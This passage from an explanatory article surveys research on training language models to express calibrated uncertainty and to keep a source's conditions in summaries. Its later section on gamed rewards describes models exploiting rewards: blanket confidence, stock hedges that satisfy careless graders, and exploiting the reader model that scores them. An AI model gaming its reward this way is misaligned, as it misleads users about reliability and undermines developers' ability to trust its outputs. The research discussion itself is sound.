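| Probability of the range | 90% | 90% if the condition holds |
| Probability of the condition | Not applicable | Not given |
| Source | Town planner | Town planner |

With only one probability field, the 90% in the right-hand column could easily be misread as the chance of the scenario. Writing "not given" also stops a later step from treating a blank as missing information and filling it in.

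A program can check such a record for gaps without having to recognize every way of expressing doubt. Kwon's checker already rejects a record with no source if the original text names one, and a similar rule could reject a scenario with no condition.

Nobody has tested these extra fields. Kwon found that labelled fields did worst when sources disagreed, because one field had to hold something like "sales said Helsinki, the account plan says Berlin". Putting the several assumptions behind the Bank of England's Scenario C in one field might cause the same problem, so each should probably have its own line.

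### Training models to express their own confidence

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, which defined calibration by its effect on readers' forecasts, also trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to meet that definition. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* describes two stages:

1. The model writes several passages on a topic. A larger model merges them into one paragraph, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the passages contained it. The small model then trains on the merged paragraphs.
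2. The small model writes new paragraphs. Another model plays the reader and uses each paragraph to estimate the probability of possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer.

If the reader gives the correct answer an 80% chance, the reward is −0.22. At 5% it is −3.0, so a paragraph that confidently misleads the reader is penalized much more heavily than one that expresses some doubt. Human readers' forecasts were considerably better calibrated with a model trained on this reward than with one trained only for factual accuracy, and they were at least as accurate.

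Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, dropped both the reader and the correct answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Calculate the share of the model's other answers that don't contradict each claim.
4. Choose a hedge that matches that share, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%.
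5. Rewrite the answer with the hedges included.

The model then learns to produce the hedged answers directly. Eikema and colleagues used ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions. They scored how well the hedges matched the consistency of the answers, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relationship. Training raised OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking it to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. After training, its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions. A model trained this way will also learn to call a wrong answer certain if it gives that answer all ten times.

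Damani and colleagues instead changed the reward for right and wrong answers. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, and one stated with 10% confidence gets −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an average of p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and accurately stating that answer's probability of being correct.

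The squared penalty matters here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that was certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. (The 2024 method avoids this because its reward depends only on the probability given to the correct answer.)

On the kind of question used in training, the new reward reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 with the ordinary reward to 0.03. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. On other kinds of question, the new reward reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21.

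Three papers from 2026 extend this work. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* moves from single answers to distributions of answers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* tries a reward based on entropy, a measure of spread. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which models also predict how well their confidence scores match the consistency of their answers. The training gives more weight to good answers when that prediction is accurate. On a refined version of the scale that Eikema and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 after this training and 0.66 after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. GPT-5 scored 0.61 with a prompt designed to help, although it answered 69% of questions correctly, against Llama's 41%.

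The Liu team kept the confidence scores as numbers until the end, when a separate model turned them into words. That seems wise, because Liu and Cohan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that a model's hedges don't have stable meanings. They tested 13 models by using the average confidence behind a phrase like "I think" to predict the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 percentage points within one set of questions and 26 points between sets.

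### Training for a source's uncertainty

All these methods compare a model's words with its own answers or with the truth, but none checks them against the uncertainty stated in a source. Some could make a summary worse. If a model answered "4.4°C" every time someone asked about warming by 2100, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would train it to call that figure certain, even though it depends on the emissions scenario SSP5-8.5. The method also uses "very likely" for 80% to 90%, whereas the IPCC uses it for at least 90%.

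*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) introduced the measure behind Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. The paper distinguishes "I am uncertain", which describes the model, from "It is uncertain", which describes the data. An assistant that summarizes scenarios also needs sentences about the source, such as "The Bank gave no probability."

Zahraei and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training models to preserve a source's uncertainty. They rebuilt the DPO training pairs so that the preferred summary was the faithful one even when the source conflicted with the model's position. This cut the gap in faithfulness from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The study was about reporting claims that conflict with a model's position, but the same approach could work for preserving the conditions attached to a forecast.

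A training recipe could have four steps:

1. Collect passages from many fields and label each one's kind, condition, range, probability status and source, using a record like the one above.
2. Write pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they include the condition.
3. Train the model to prefer the faithful summary in each pair, then continue with a reward that penalizes errors in both directions.
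4. Test it on fields and reports that it didn't see in training.

The pairs in the second step need care. If the summary with the condition is always the right one, the model may learn to add conditions everywhere, or just to prefer longer summaries. To prevent this, the same two summaries should appear with different sources:

| Source | "The planner forecasts 160 megawatts in 2035" | "The planner says demand will be 160 megawatts in 2035 if the data centre opens" |
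|---|---|---|
| If the data centre opens, peak demand in 2035 will be 160 megawatts | Rejected | Preferred |
| Peak demand in 2035 will be 160 megawatts, whether or not the data centre opens | Preferred | Rejected |

Both sources mention the data centre, so the model has to read how it relates to the number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly used contrasting examples to correct biases in reward models.

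Some preferred summaries should also report the source accurately and then state the assistant's disagreement in a separate sentence. When Zahraei and colleagues told models not to add their own knowledge or judgement, Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of sensitive topics. Much of its earlier success on those topics had come from reporting the claim and adding a separate disclaimer.

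For the reward in the third step, a simple version could score how the summary presents each claim:

| Source | Presented as a forecast | Presented as a scenario | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Scenario | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a model scores 1 for correctly labeling a claim as a scenario or a forecast, −1 for confusing the two, and 0 for leaving the claim out. If the training set has equal numbers of scenarios and forecasts, a model that calls everything a scenario averages 0, and one that is right 80% of the time averages 0.6. The zero for omissions should apply only to claims that a summary can reasonably leave out, not to a forecast that the user asked about.

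When a source gives a probability, developers could adapt the 2024 reader method. The reader model would estimate the probability from the summary, and the reward would decrease as the squared difference between that estimate and the source's figure increased. If the source gave 90%, summaries that led the reader model to estimate 81% or 99% would receive the same penalty. When the source gives no probability, the reader model should report that there is none.

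None of the studies above shows that this proposed method would work for conditions. Labelling the passages would be the main expense.

### Reports that go through several rewrites

A research agent is an assistant that searches for sources and writes a long report in stages. It may rewrite the same claim in its notes, in a draft section and in the introduction. If each rewrite kept 80% of the conditions attached to claims and the losses were independent, about 51% would remain after all three.

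Repeated paraphrasing may remove uncertainty more slowly than it would if each loss were independent. In the radiology test by Belem and colleagues, the share of sentences that had become more certain only doubled between the first paraphrase and the fifth. Independent losses would have more than tripled it, so some sentences are probably much more likely to lose their uncertainty than others.

Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built an agent with a planner that outlines the report, a researcher that searches for evidence and gives confidence scores, and a writer that drafts the report. The scores reflect how well the evidence supports a claim, which may have little to do with how certain the source was. In a published example about an investor's principles, the score rose from 3 to 8 after the agent opened a page whose text only repeated its headline.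 Such an agent could therefore give a high score to a headline that omitted a condition stated in its source. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether hedges survived from one stage to the next.

Kwon ran a ten-session pilot to find where the loss happens. A model took notes from a source and then compressed them into memory. An automatic check suggested that most of the loss occurred during note-taking, but reading the notes by hand suggested that it occurred later. Kwon left the question unresolved.

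The pilot also tested a repair in which a checker looked for qualifications that a note had lost and the model put them back, usually in brackets. The model did this in eight of the ten notes, but none of the final results changed because the next step removed the qualifications again. Ten sessions can't establish much, but the result suggests that repairing one draft won't help if a later step can undo the repair.

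A better design would store each claim once, in a labelled record, and let later stages select records without rewriting them. Only the final writer would turn the records into prose, and a checker would compare each finished sentence with the original source. Each claim would then be rewritten only twice, once into the record and once into prose, regardless of how many stages the agent had.

### Gamed rewards and blanket hedging

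A model may find ways to raise its score on any automatic reward without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time could attach 60% confidence to every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Similarly, a summarizer might satisfy a careless grader with a stock phrase such as "depending on assumptions", without telling readers what the assumptions are. A grader should therefore require the summary to state the specific assumptions.

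A model may also learn to exploit the artificial reader that scores its text. The 2024 method reduces this risk by penalizing the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers should still check the results with human readers.

Repeating the same hedge is a smaller problem, but an irritating one. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual measures don't penalize it. In their comparison with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, people judged the hedges from Liu and colleagues' method more natural 98% of the time.

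Models may already hedge too much in some kinds of writing. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 225 essays and found that "performed hesitancy" was twice as common in the models' essays as in people's. The term refers to writing that sounds uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is. This is weak evidence about the models' normal behaviour, since the prompt told them to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty.

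Excessive hedging is also bad for users. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time and looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. If an assistant hedges everything, its users will either check claims that don't need checking or learn to ignore the hedges.

Overconfidence may do more lasting damage than underconfidence. In the same study, one group saw five overconfident answers early in the game and another saw five underconfident ones. On the rounds where the hedges were accurate, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and seeing five underconfident answers is very different from using an assistant that hedges constantly, so this result doesn't justify constant hedging.
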